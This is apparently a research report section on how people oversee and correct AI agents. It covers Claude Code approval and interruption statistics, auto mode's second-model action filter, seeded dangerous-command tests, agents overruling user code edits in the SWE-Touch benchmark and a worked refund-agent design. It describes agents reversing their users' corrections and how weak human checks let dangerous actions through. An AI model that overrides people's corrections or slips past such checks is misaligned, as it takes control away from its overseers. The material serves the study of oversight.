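*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5 per cent interruptions and 41 per cent pushback in the April release. The revised version includes so many new developers that the increase in pushback could easily come from the change in sample. Still, users kept a much larger share of the agents' code than before and did not object any less.

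### From approving steps to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

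The figures may have a simpler explanation. A user who approves each action can reject a bad command before it runs. Once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt the agent to stop the same command. She would then interrupt more often even if she paid no more attention than before.

Some algebra shows how much this could explain. Let *a* be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve each action, and *b* the percentage when they have turned approvals off. If experience changes only how often people turn approvals off, then

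0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 5

0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 9

The solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, so people would have to interrupt about twenty times as often without approvals as with them. The calculation is rough because it treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, but with a difference that large, something else probably changes with experience too. Anthropic could test this by reporting the two interruption rates separately.

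The mix of users changes as the number of sessions increases. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who found it tiresome to watch an agent may have given up much earlier, in which case the rise partly reflects who stayed.

If experienced users are monitoring the agent, their interruptions should mostly correct mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, people already had enough help, and in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to add context or correct the agent in only about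 3 per cent of turns.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. These users could still have been paying attention, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and many turns presumably needed no correction. Users can also wait for a short turn to finish and then push back, as most of the developers in SWE-chat seem to have done.

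Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They probably had fewer errors to correct, so a rise in interruptions isn't in itself a sign of better oversight.

Watching an agent closely doesn't guarantee that people will question its choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose it 86 per cent of the time. The random assignment means the agent was not just echoing what the analysts already wanted. But such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the result is better evidence of the agent's influence than of people's failure to correct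 mistakes.

### Permission prompts and auto mode

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command or change a file, users nearly always grant it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

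The expected-value rule predicts the gap, because a plan contains more decisions that could be wrong, and a bad plan wastes more work than most bad commands. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, which may make them more willing to read each one. The effort of rejecting doesn't explain the gap, because a user can reject a plan about as easily as a command.

The same rejections may appear in SWE-chat as interruptions. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented a plan, although plans made up only 0.1 per cent of the agents' actions. If Claude Code's share of turns is the same as its share of sessions, its users interrupted about 7,100 turns, roughly 1,000 of them at a plan. That would be about 35 per cent of the 2,966 plans in the dataset. The similarity to Anthropic's 39 per cent suggests that many of these interruptions are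 rejections.

An approval rate of 97 per cent might be sensible, since most commands are harmless. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic concludes that people do worse as sessions get longer. That is plausible, but the drop could also have occurred because testers who clicked through everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people at their own computers may be more careful. Even if real users refused three times as many, they would still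 approve more than half of such commands.

In auto mode, software makes most permission decisions. Claude Code reads files and edits code inside the project without asking, since users can review and undo those edits later. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, a second AI model reads the user's messages and the proposed action, then allows or blocks it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can also ask for permission itself.

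In auto mode, the user can still interrupt, push back and change the rules, but she no longer gets a routine chance to reject each action before it happens. She may also have to correct the second model when it blocks something she wants. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

In the seeded test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those it allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, an increase of less than one percentage point.

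People look better in an earlier test, in which auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. But the sample favours cases that people noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

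All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

By June 2026, half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These settings reduce the number of corrections people can make later.

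On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans, unless the user had chosen another mode. Since then, a new user may see no approval prompts because she never changed the default, so a rising share of sessions without approvals is no longer good evidence that people trust the agent more.

### Objections in editors and at the command line

Some coding agents work inside an editor, where the programmer has the files open. Others run at the command line, where she mostly sees a conversation. Tang and colleagues compared the two kinds in 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from the April release of SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published with the tool SpecStory.

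A language model searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93 per cent of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

Only 9.33 per cent of the episodes were visibly resolved within the conversation. In 91.49 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer explicitly corrected it. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in the remaining 2.99 per cent.

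Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected, so the study left out cases where an agent noticed a failed test and repaired the code before the developer said anything. The very high share of fixes that followed a correction is partly a result of this rule, and doesn't show that agents rarely fix their own mistakes.

Silent edits are also missing from the chat logs, because a developer who sees a wrong line and changes it herself has corrected the agent without writing a message. Tang and colleagues excluded these edits from their study and counted a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in the chat. Baumann and colleagues' comparison of code with commits can detect silent edits, but it doesn't show why people made them.

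The few takeovers fit the idea that people use whatever is easiest. Developers took over in 7.31 per cent of the resolved episodes in editors and 3.02 per cent at the command line. They took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked (13.33 per cent of cases). Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what the agent should reverse. However, these percentages come from only about 80 takeovers, and the two settings use different agents.

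Agents broke an explicit instruction in 32.26 per cent of episodes in editors and 49.49 per cent at the command line. Developers objected less at the command line overall, so the higher share there does not mean that agents disobeyed more often. Multiplying each share by the number of episodes per turn gives a rough rate for each kind of problem.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per 100 user turns | 13.2 | 5.1 |
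| Broken instructions, share of episodes | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Broken instructions per 100 turns | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Faulty code, share of episodes | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Faulty code per 100 turns | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Developers objected less often per turn at the command line than in an editor, both to faulty code and to broken instructions. The drop was much larger for faulty code, so broken instructions make up a larger share of objections at the command line. Developers there may have met fewer faults, or noticed fewer because they weren't reading the code. Silent edits probably don't explain the difference, since small faults are easier to fix quietly in an editor, where the recorded rate was higher.

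Tang and colleagues' rate of 5 episodes per 100 turns at the command line is also only about a ninth of the 46 pushbacks per 100 turns in SWE-chat. About 69 per cent of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions come from SWE-chat's first release, so the developers overlap heavily and most of the gap must come from how the researchers counted. One episode can include several objections, and Tang and colleagues discarded nearly half of the episodes their model first proposed.

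### Harder tasks and different users

People tend to give agents more freedom on complicated work, where there is also more to correct. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones when using agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. If experienced users take on harder tasks, they could interrupt more often without supervising the agent any differently.

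How often users correct an agent also depends on the task. In SWE-chat, pushback reached 74 per cent for work on the visible parts of websites and apps, where a user can see at a glance that something looks wrong. Users also interrupted and pushed back more when they asked agents to write code than when they asked them to explain or test it. A team that moved from explanations to website design would therefore correct its agent more often even if the level of automation stayed the same.

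The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their conversations, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool. These developers may be more skilled than most users, or more careful because others can read what they write. Anthropic's data are much broader. Its study of expertise in Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people. But the data come from one company's products, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers can't read the conversations to check how Claude labelled them.

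Recording more sessions with the same agent won't show what users would have done with a more autonomous one. Researchers also can't simply replay a recorded session with a different agent, as Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) explain in *SWE-WhatIf*. If the user objected to an early commit and the new agent doesn't commit early, the recorded objection no longer makes sense. Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that adapts its replies to the new agent. Another model compared the simulated user's predictions of the real user's next message with the actual messages and rated their similarity at 53 out of 100. This was the best score among the simulators they tested, but it is too low for simulated users to replace real ones in a study of correction.

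The change of default in August 2026 offers a better comparison because Anthropic made it for many users at once. Researchers could follow the same people for a month before and after the change and count interruptions, pushback and hand edits on similar tasks. People who had already chosen their own setting could serve as a comparison group, though they may be more careful than the rest. The others would stop about as many bad actions as before if they interrupted the agent where they used to reject prompts, and fewer if they had stopped paying attention.

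## Designing oversight so that people can correct the system

If people correct a system less because they notice fewer of its errors, its designer can try to make them check more carefully. If they notice the errors but can't easily fix them, the designer should give them better controls. Either change can slow people down or make them reject good output, so the designer should test it before anyone relies on it.

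### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think about a decision before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

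In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change that choice. Everyone could choose any ingredient from the same lists, so people could correct the suggestion in the same ways in every version.

| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forcing functions |
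|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the wrong ingredient that the AI suggested | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

People followed fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing functions, but they weren't more accurate overall. They also rated these versions as more complex. On a stricter measure, which counted how often people copied the AI's whole swap, the fall from 30 to 26 per cent was not statistically significant.

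The first two rows imply that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Since the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, people must have removed the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with ordinary advice when the AI was right, and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, it improves accuracy only when

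19*e* > 5(1 − *e*)

or when *e* is above about 0.21. This is a rough estimate, because Buçinca and colleagues did not test the 5-point loss separately and people may treat a more reliable AI differently. It suggests using forcing functions where the AI is often wrong, or where a missed error does far more harm than a needless change.

Warning people about errors takes less of their time. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated them. For each of two jobs, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. People could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details. One group read a warning that such systems make errors. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. A third group read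 neither.

In the first task, people who read the warning opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group that read neither message. The reminder about responsibility did not significantly change how much people checked, and neither message significantly improved their selections. However, the group without a message already chose 4.1 of the 5 right applicants in the first task, so there was little room to improve. The data are still compatible with a gain of up to about 0.7 applicants from the warning.

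People who read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly, so confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. In both tasks, people who checked more made better choices, but this may only be because careful people both check more and choose better.

### Prompts and policies for AI agents

An approval prompt also makes people pause, but users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its prompts before auto mode began handling most of them. Users can instead write rules in advance about what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such policies with approval prompts and an automatic mode. Overreach here means acting beyond what the user authorised.

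In the first randomised sample of 94 people, policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 people wrote policies, so the true gap between policies and prompts could be about 10 to 40 points. The result makes sense because a policy is a settings change people make before seeing the bad action, while a prompt shows them the action.

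People with prompts refused about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that each person in the policy experiment saw several bad actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one. People may pay more attention when errors are common, so a test with too many planted errors can make oversight look better than it is.

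According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that agents should ask for people's approval only when an action is uncertain or has a large impact. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which a reviewer tires as she receives more requests, so she can miss more of the dangerous ones if she is sent everything. The model uses real risk scores but no human reviewers.

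A short list has a cost, because the reviewer never sees the dangerous actions left off it. Let *g* be the share of dangerous actions that make the list, and let *h* be the share that the reviewer catches among those she sees. The short list stops more of them when

*g* × *h*(short list) > *h*(everything)

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a reviewer who saw only a short list of actions would stop more dangerous ones than a reviewer who saw every action, provided the list contained more than about 29 per cent of the dangerous actions. This estimate is too favourable to the short list if the testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful to begin with. A reviewer who catches only 17 per cent of the dangerous actions on a short list is also a poor safeguard.

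The wording of the prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs a script called "setup" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

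### Stopping an agent or changing its plan

People who can only approve or reject an agent's action cannot fix a small mistake in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the person only confirms the action, while the other returns control to her so that she can edit the action's details before it runs.

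*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Human oversight helped, largely because people often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they were less aware of the manipulation because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. This fits the earlier prediction that people who monitor a system will rely on cruder corrections.

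Other corrections happen before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers configure agents to prevent mistakes they expect, and revise plans with the agents before any code exists. A log of interruptions would not record this work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) shows how researchers can study these early corrections. Users edited an agent's plan and then took part in carrying it out, and the researchers assessed the plan separately from the actions. Without that separation, researchers could credit plan review with preventing errors that people caught later.

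Showing people more of the agent's reasoning may not help much. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1 per cent of software practitioners said they sometimes skipped the reasoning or read less of it because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

### Making actions reversible

People could safely leave an agent alone for longer if they could undo whatever it did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their draft label differed from the tool's supplied label. Their own labels are also uncertain, since an AI-assisted review of 148 tools agreed with their labels for only 75.

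Success in reversing changes to files, databases and text in web browsers depended on whether the earlier version had been saved and what had changed since. An undo button that works in a demonstration can therefore fail an hour later, after someone else has edited the same record.

Restoring the old value may not complete the repair. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, also measures whether the agent told the user about the error, got her agreement to the fix, and made no other changes without her consent. Both studies test the technical side of recovery. They don't show whether people correct an agent more often, or check it less, when they know they can undo its actions.

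### Herrmann's requirements for an intervention interface

The taxonomy of interventions described earlier comes with a list of what an interface needs to support them. Herrmann says that people should be able to

- find the information they need to decide whether and how to intervene, without having to remember the system's earlier state
- reach the controls quickly and choose among the kinds of intervention that suit the task
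- correct what the system senses, decides or does separately
- see when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control, even if somebody else started it
- end an intervention quickly and undo its effects
- record what they did and why, so that the organisation can improve the system.

Some of the systems described earlier would not have met these requirements. At Nagoya, the stabiliser's position was hard to see from the pilots' seats, and Helios gave border staff no proper way to record errors. But these cases don't prove that meeting the requirements would prevent accidents. Herrmann says that no empirical studies have derived such requirements and that nobody has built a complete intervention interface. He also thinks laboratory tests are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems. Seeded errors partly solve this, since researchers can decide when the problem occurs.

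The requirements can also conflict. If people have to write down a reason for every correction, as Home Office officials do when they reject a recommendation, correcting becomes more work than accepting. A designer could make the reason optional, or ask for it after the correction has taken effect. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that repeatedly correcting an AI can take more effort than doing the task by hand, and recommends letting users switch the feature off if this happens.

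*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen principles, including that machines should defer to people. Two groups of practitioners, 21 people in all, applied the principles to existing designs. Their feedback helped clarify the principles, but it doesn't show whether people would be better at correcting a system that follows them.

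### Which proposals for overseeing agents have evidence

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills oversight requires, much as Bainbridge argued about monitoring industrial plants. If developers then train agents on the overseers' approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that tired people accept easily. Mitchell and colleagues cite related research to support this hypothesized feedback loop, but they did not test it.

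They list ways to prevent the decline, some for developers and others for employers. The table pairs the main ones with the closest tests described so far, most of which did not involve AI agents.

| Proposal | Closest test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's advice, or choose when to see it | Buçinca and colleagues | People followed fewer wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy did not improve |
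| Require approval for consequential actions | Anthropic's planted commands | Testers refused 13.6% |
| Specify in advance what the agent may do alone | *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Policies blocked less overreach than prompts |
| Add a second reviewer | Skitka's second study | A co-pilot made no difference |
| Train people to expect certain errors | Skitka's second study | People followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events |
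| Reward good oversight | Beck and colleagues | A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference |
| Plant errors to measure attention | Anthropic's planted commands | The test exposed poor checking, but did not try to improve it |
| Review related actions as a batch | None | |
| Enforce breaks, rotate staff, or practise without AI | None | |
| Track whether reviewers stop asking for information | None; a new proposal | |
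| Track whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | None; a new proposal | |

Enforced breaks seem sensible if people refuse fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but researchers still need to test directly whether breaks help. They could give half of the reviewers a break after 30 prompts and compare how many deliberately planted errors each group catches afterwards.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. A reviewer whose manager checks how long she spends on each case can leave the page open while she does something else. A falling rate of disagreement is also weak evidence of careless reviewing unless errors are planted, because the agent may have improved.

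Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine judge the results it returns, while users of an agent have to authorise actions that are already part of a longer plan. This difference explains why the new task is harder, but not whether people get better at it with practice. Only studies that follow the same reviewers for months could answer that.

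### Agents that overrule a correction

A correction is of little use if the system reverses it. On the A300 at Nagoya, the autopilot moved the stabiliser against the pilots' push. Similarly, a coding agent can rewrite a line that its user has just fixed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called SWE-Touch to test how agents respond when someone edits their code during a task.

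In the main test, nine AI models worked on the same 200 programming tasks. When an agent reached an important part of the code, the testing software changed a few lines there and sent a message saying the user had made the change. It could repeat this up to three times. The edits looked plausible but were deliberately wrong, so the agent could finish the task only by changing them.

On average, the edits reduced the share of tasks that agents solved by 7.7 percentage points. The loss ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Tan and colleagues then examined cases in which the agent solved a task without the edits but failed it with them. In 63.3 per cent of these cases, the user's wrong code was still active at the end. In others, the agent had replaced it with something else that didn't work.

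An agent that scores well on this test is good at overruling its user. In a sample of runs, GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the last wrong edit 90 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 80 per cent. The user would want this if she had made a mistake, but the same habit would be harmful if her edit were right and the agent had misunderstood the task.

A control experiment with seven of the models used small edits that did not conflict with the task. The average share of tasks solved changed by only 0.1 points, so having someone else edit the code did not by itself hurt performance. But this doesn't show that the agents kept the edits, because an agent could rewrite a harmless edit and still pass the tests. To find out whether agents keep correct fixes, researchers would need to plant mistakes in an agent's own work, have a user fix them by hand, and check whether the fixes remain.

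Telling the agent about an edit isn't a reliable solution either. Four models received the incorrect edits with and without a message. With three edits, one model did slightly better with the message and the other three did slightly worse. A safer design would mark the lines a person has changed and make the agent ask before altering them. The agent could still point out that an edit breaks a test, and the person would decide what to do.

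### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include some systems for hiring, policing and migration. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to

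- decide not to use the system in a particular situation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

In this report's terms, the Article covers rejection, override, undoing and interruption. It doesn't specifically require a direct edit, a redo request or a settings change. A screen that lets an official reject a recommendation and enter her own decision could therefore meet this part of the Article, even if she has to start again to fix one wrong field.

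The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply mostly from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and raised two objections to them. People are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can also make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because its makers and the agency using it can point to the person who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that person may be blamed for a system they had little power to correct.

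Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. The Home Office's response to criticism of its tools illustrates his concern. It said that AI does not replace human decisions, which may be true but doesn't show that officials catch the tools' mistakes.

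There is still a good case for requiring controls. When border staff got a way to report errors in Helios, the Home Office removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Call workers in Allegheny County caught some faulty risk scores that the tool's designers had missed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take in advance, so somebody has to be able to respond to unexpected ones.

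Green's objection is therefore strongest against treating a human reviewer as proof that a system is safe. The right to override a decision still helps a person who has noticed an error. But regulators should also ask what share of errors reviewers catch, and reject systems that would be unacceptable at that rate.

### A refund agent in veto mode

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 500 refund requests a day. In approval mode, the agent proposes to pay or refuse each refund, and nothing happens until an employee approves the proposal, changes the amount or rejects it. To save time, the shop moves to veto mode, in which each decision takes effect after an hour unless an employee objects.

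If the shop changes only the timing, employees lose some of their power to correct the agent. The table lists what they need to keep or gain.

| Form of correction | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Change the amount before approving | Keep the amount editable until the money leaves |
| Rejection | Reject the proposal | Reject it before the deadline |
| Interruption | Not needed, since nothing happens without approval | Add a button to hold one refund and another to stop all of them |
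| Takeover | Handle the case by hand | Keep this option, and prevent the agent from reopening the case |
| Settings change | Useful but not essential | Add a temporary limit above which refunds need approval again |
| Undoing | Rarely needed before approval | Add a way to cancel payments and reverse refusals |

Employees need the hold button because they may suspect a mistake but not have time to investigate. If they could only reject the refund or let it through, they would have to guess. When an employee presses the stop button, the agent should leave unpaid refunds in the queue rather than pay or delete them.

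Money is hard to recover once it is in a customer's bank account, so a delay before payment is more useful than an undo button afterwards. A wrong refusal is easier to reverse, but employees have to know about it to do so. The queue should therefore include refusals, and customers should be able to ask for a person to review their case.

The agent must also respect what the employee decides. If she reduces a refund from £80 to £30 and the customer complains, the agent shouldn't restore the £80 without asking her.

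For each request, the shop should log

- the agent's proposal, the evidence it used and the mode it was in
- the buttons on the employee's screen and the time left to use them
- whether and when she opened the case
- the form, size and time of each correction, with a reason if she gave one
- whether the money had already left, and whether the agent later changed her decision.

Without the second and third items, a refund that an employee chose not to change would look the same as one she never saw or could not correct.

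The shop can then test its oversight with seeded errors. It copies old requests whose correct outcome it knows and plants mistakes in the agent's decisions on them, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a refusal of a valid claim. The copies use dummy accounts so that the tests don't affect real customers. The shop also includes copies without mistakes to measure how often employees change a correct decision. It should tell employees that tests take place and avoid using the results to discipline individuals.

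Ideally, the shop assigns employees to the two modes at random. If it expects the share of seeded errors corrected to fall from 60 to 40 per cent, the number it needs in each mode for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

so 100 would be enough. At five seeded errors a day in each mode, the test would take 20 working days. But if 4 per cent of the agent's decisions were wrong, the shop would be adding ten seeded errors a day to 20 real ones, which might make employees more alert than usual. One a day in each mode would add only a tenth to the number of errors, but the test would take 100 working days. The formula treats every case as independent, so the shop needs more if only a few employees handle them all.

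After each case that an employee opens, the screen asks whether anything was wrong. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Outcome of 100 seeded errors | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 60 | 40 |
| Noticed but not corrected | 5 | 25 |
| Opened, but the error missed | 25 | 10 |
| Never opened | 10 | 25 |

Employees noticed 65 errors in each mode but corrected a third fewer in veto mode, so training them to be more alert would not address the cause of the drop. The shop can use the log to narrow down the cause. If employees usually found the errors after the money had left, the shop should lengthen the delay. If they found them in time but left them alone, it should look at how much work a correction takes and whether people are reluctant to change a decision that the screen presents as final.

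The shop could then repeat the test with a longer delay. If employees again corrected about 60 errors, the lack of time would explain the drop. If they had noticed only 45 errors in veto mode to begin with, better controls would not have been enough, and the shop would have had more reason to return the riskiest refunds to approval mode.

The shop also has to decide whether veto mode is worth using. If employees catch real errors as often as seeded ones, then with 20 wrong decisions a day they would catch 12 in approval mode and 8 in veto mode. If an uncorrected error costs £40, the four extra missed errors would cost the shop £160 a day. Saving five hours of work at £20 an hour would recover only £100, so veto mode would lose money unless the longer delay brought the number of corrections back up. The calculation should also include needless changes and any harm to customers that doesn't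 appear in the shop's accounts.
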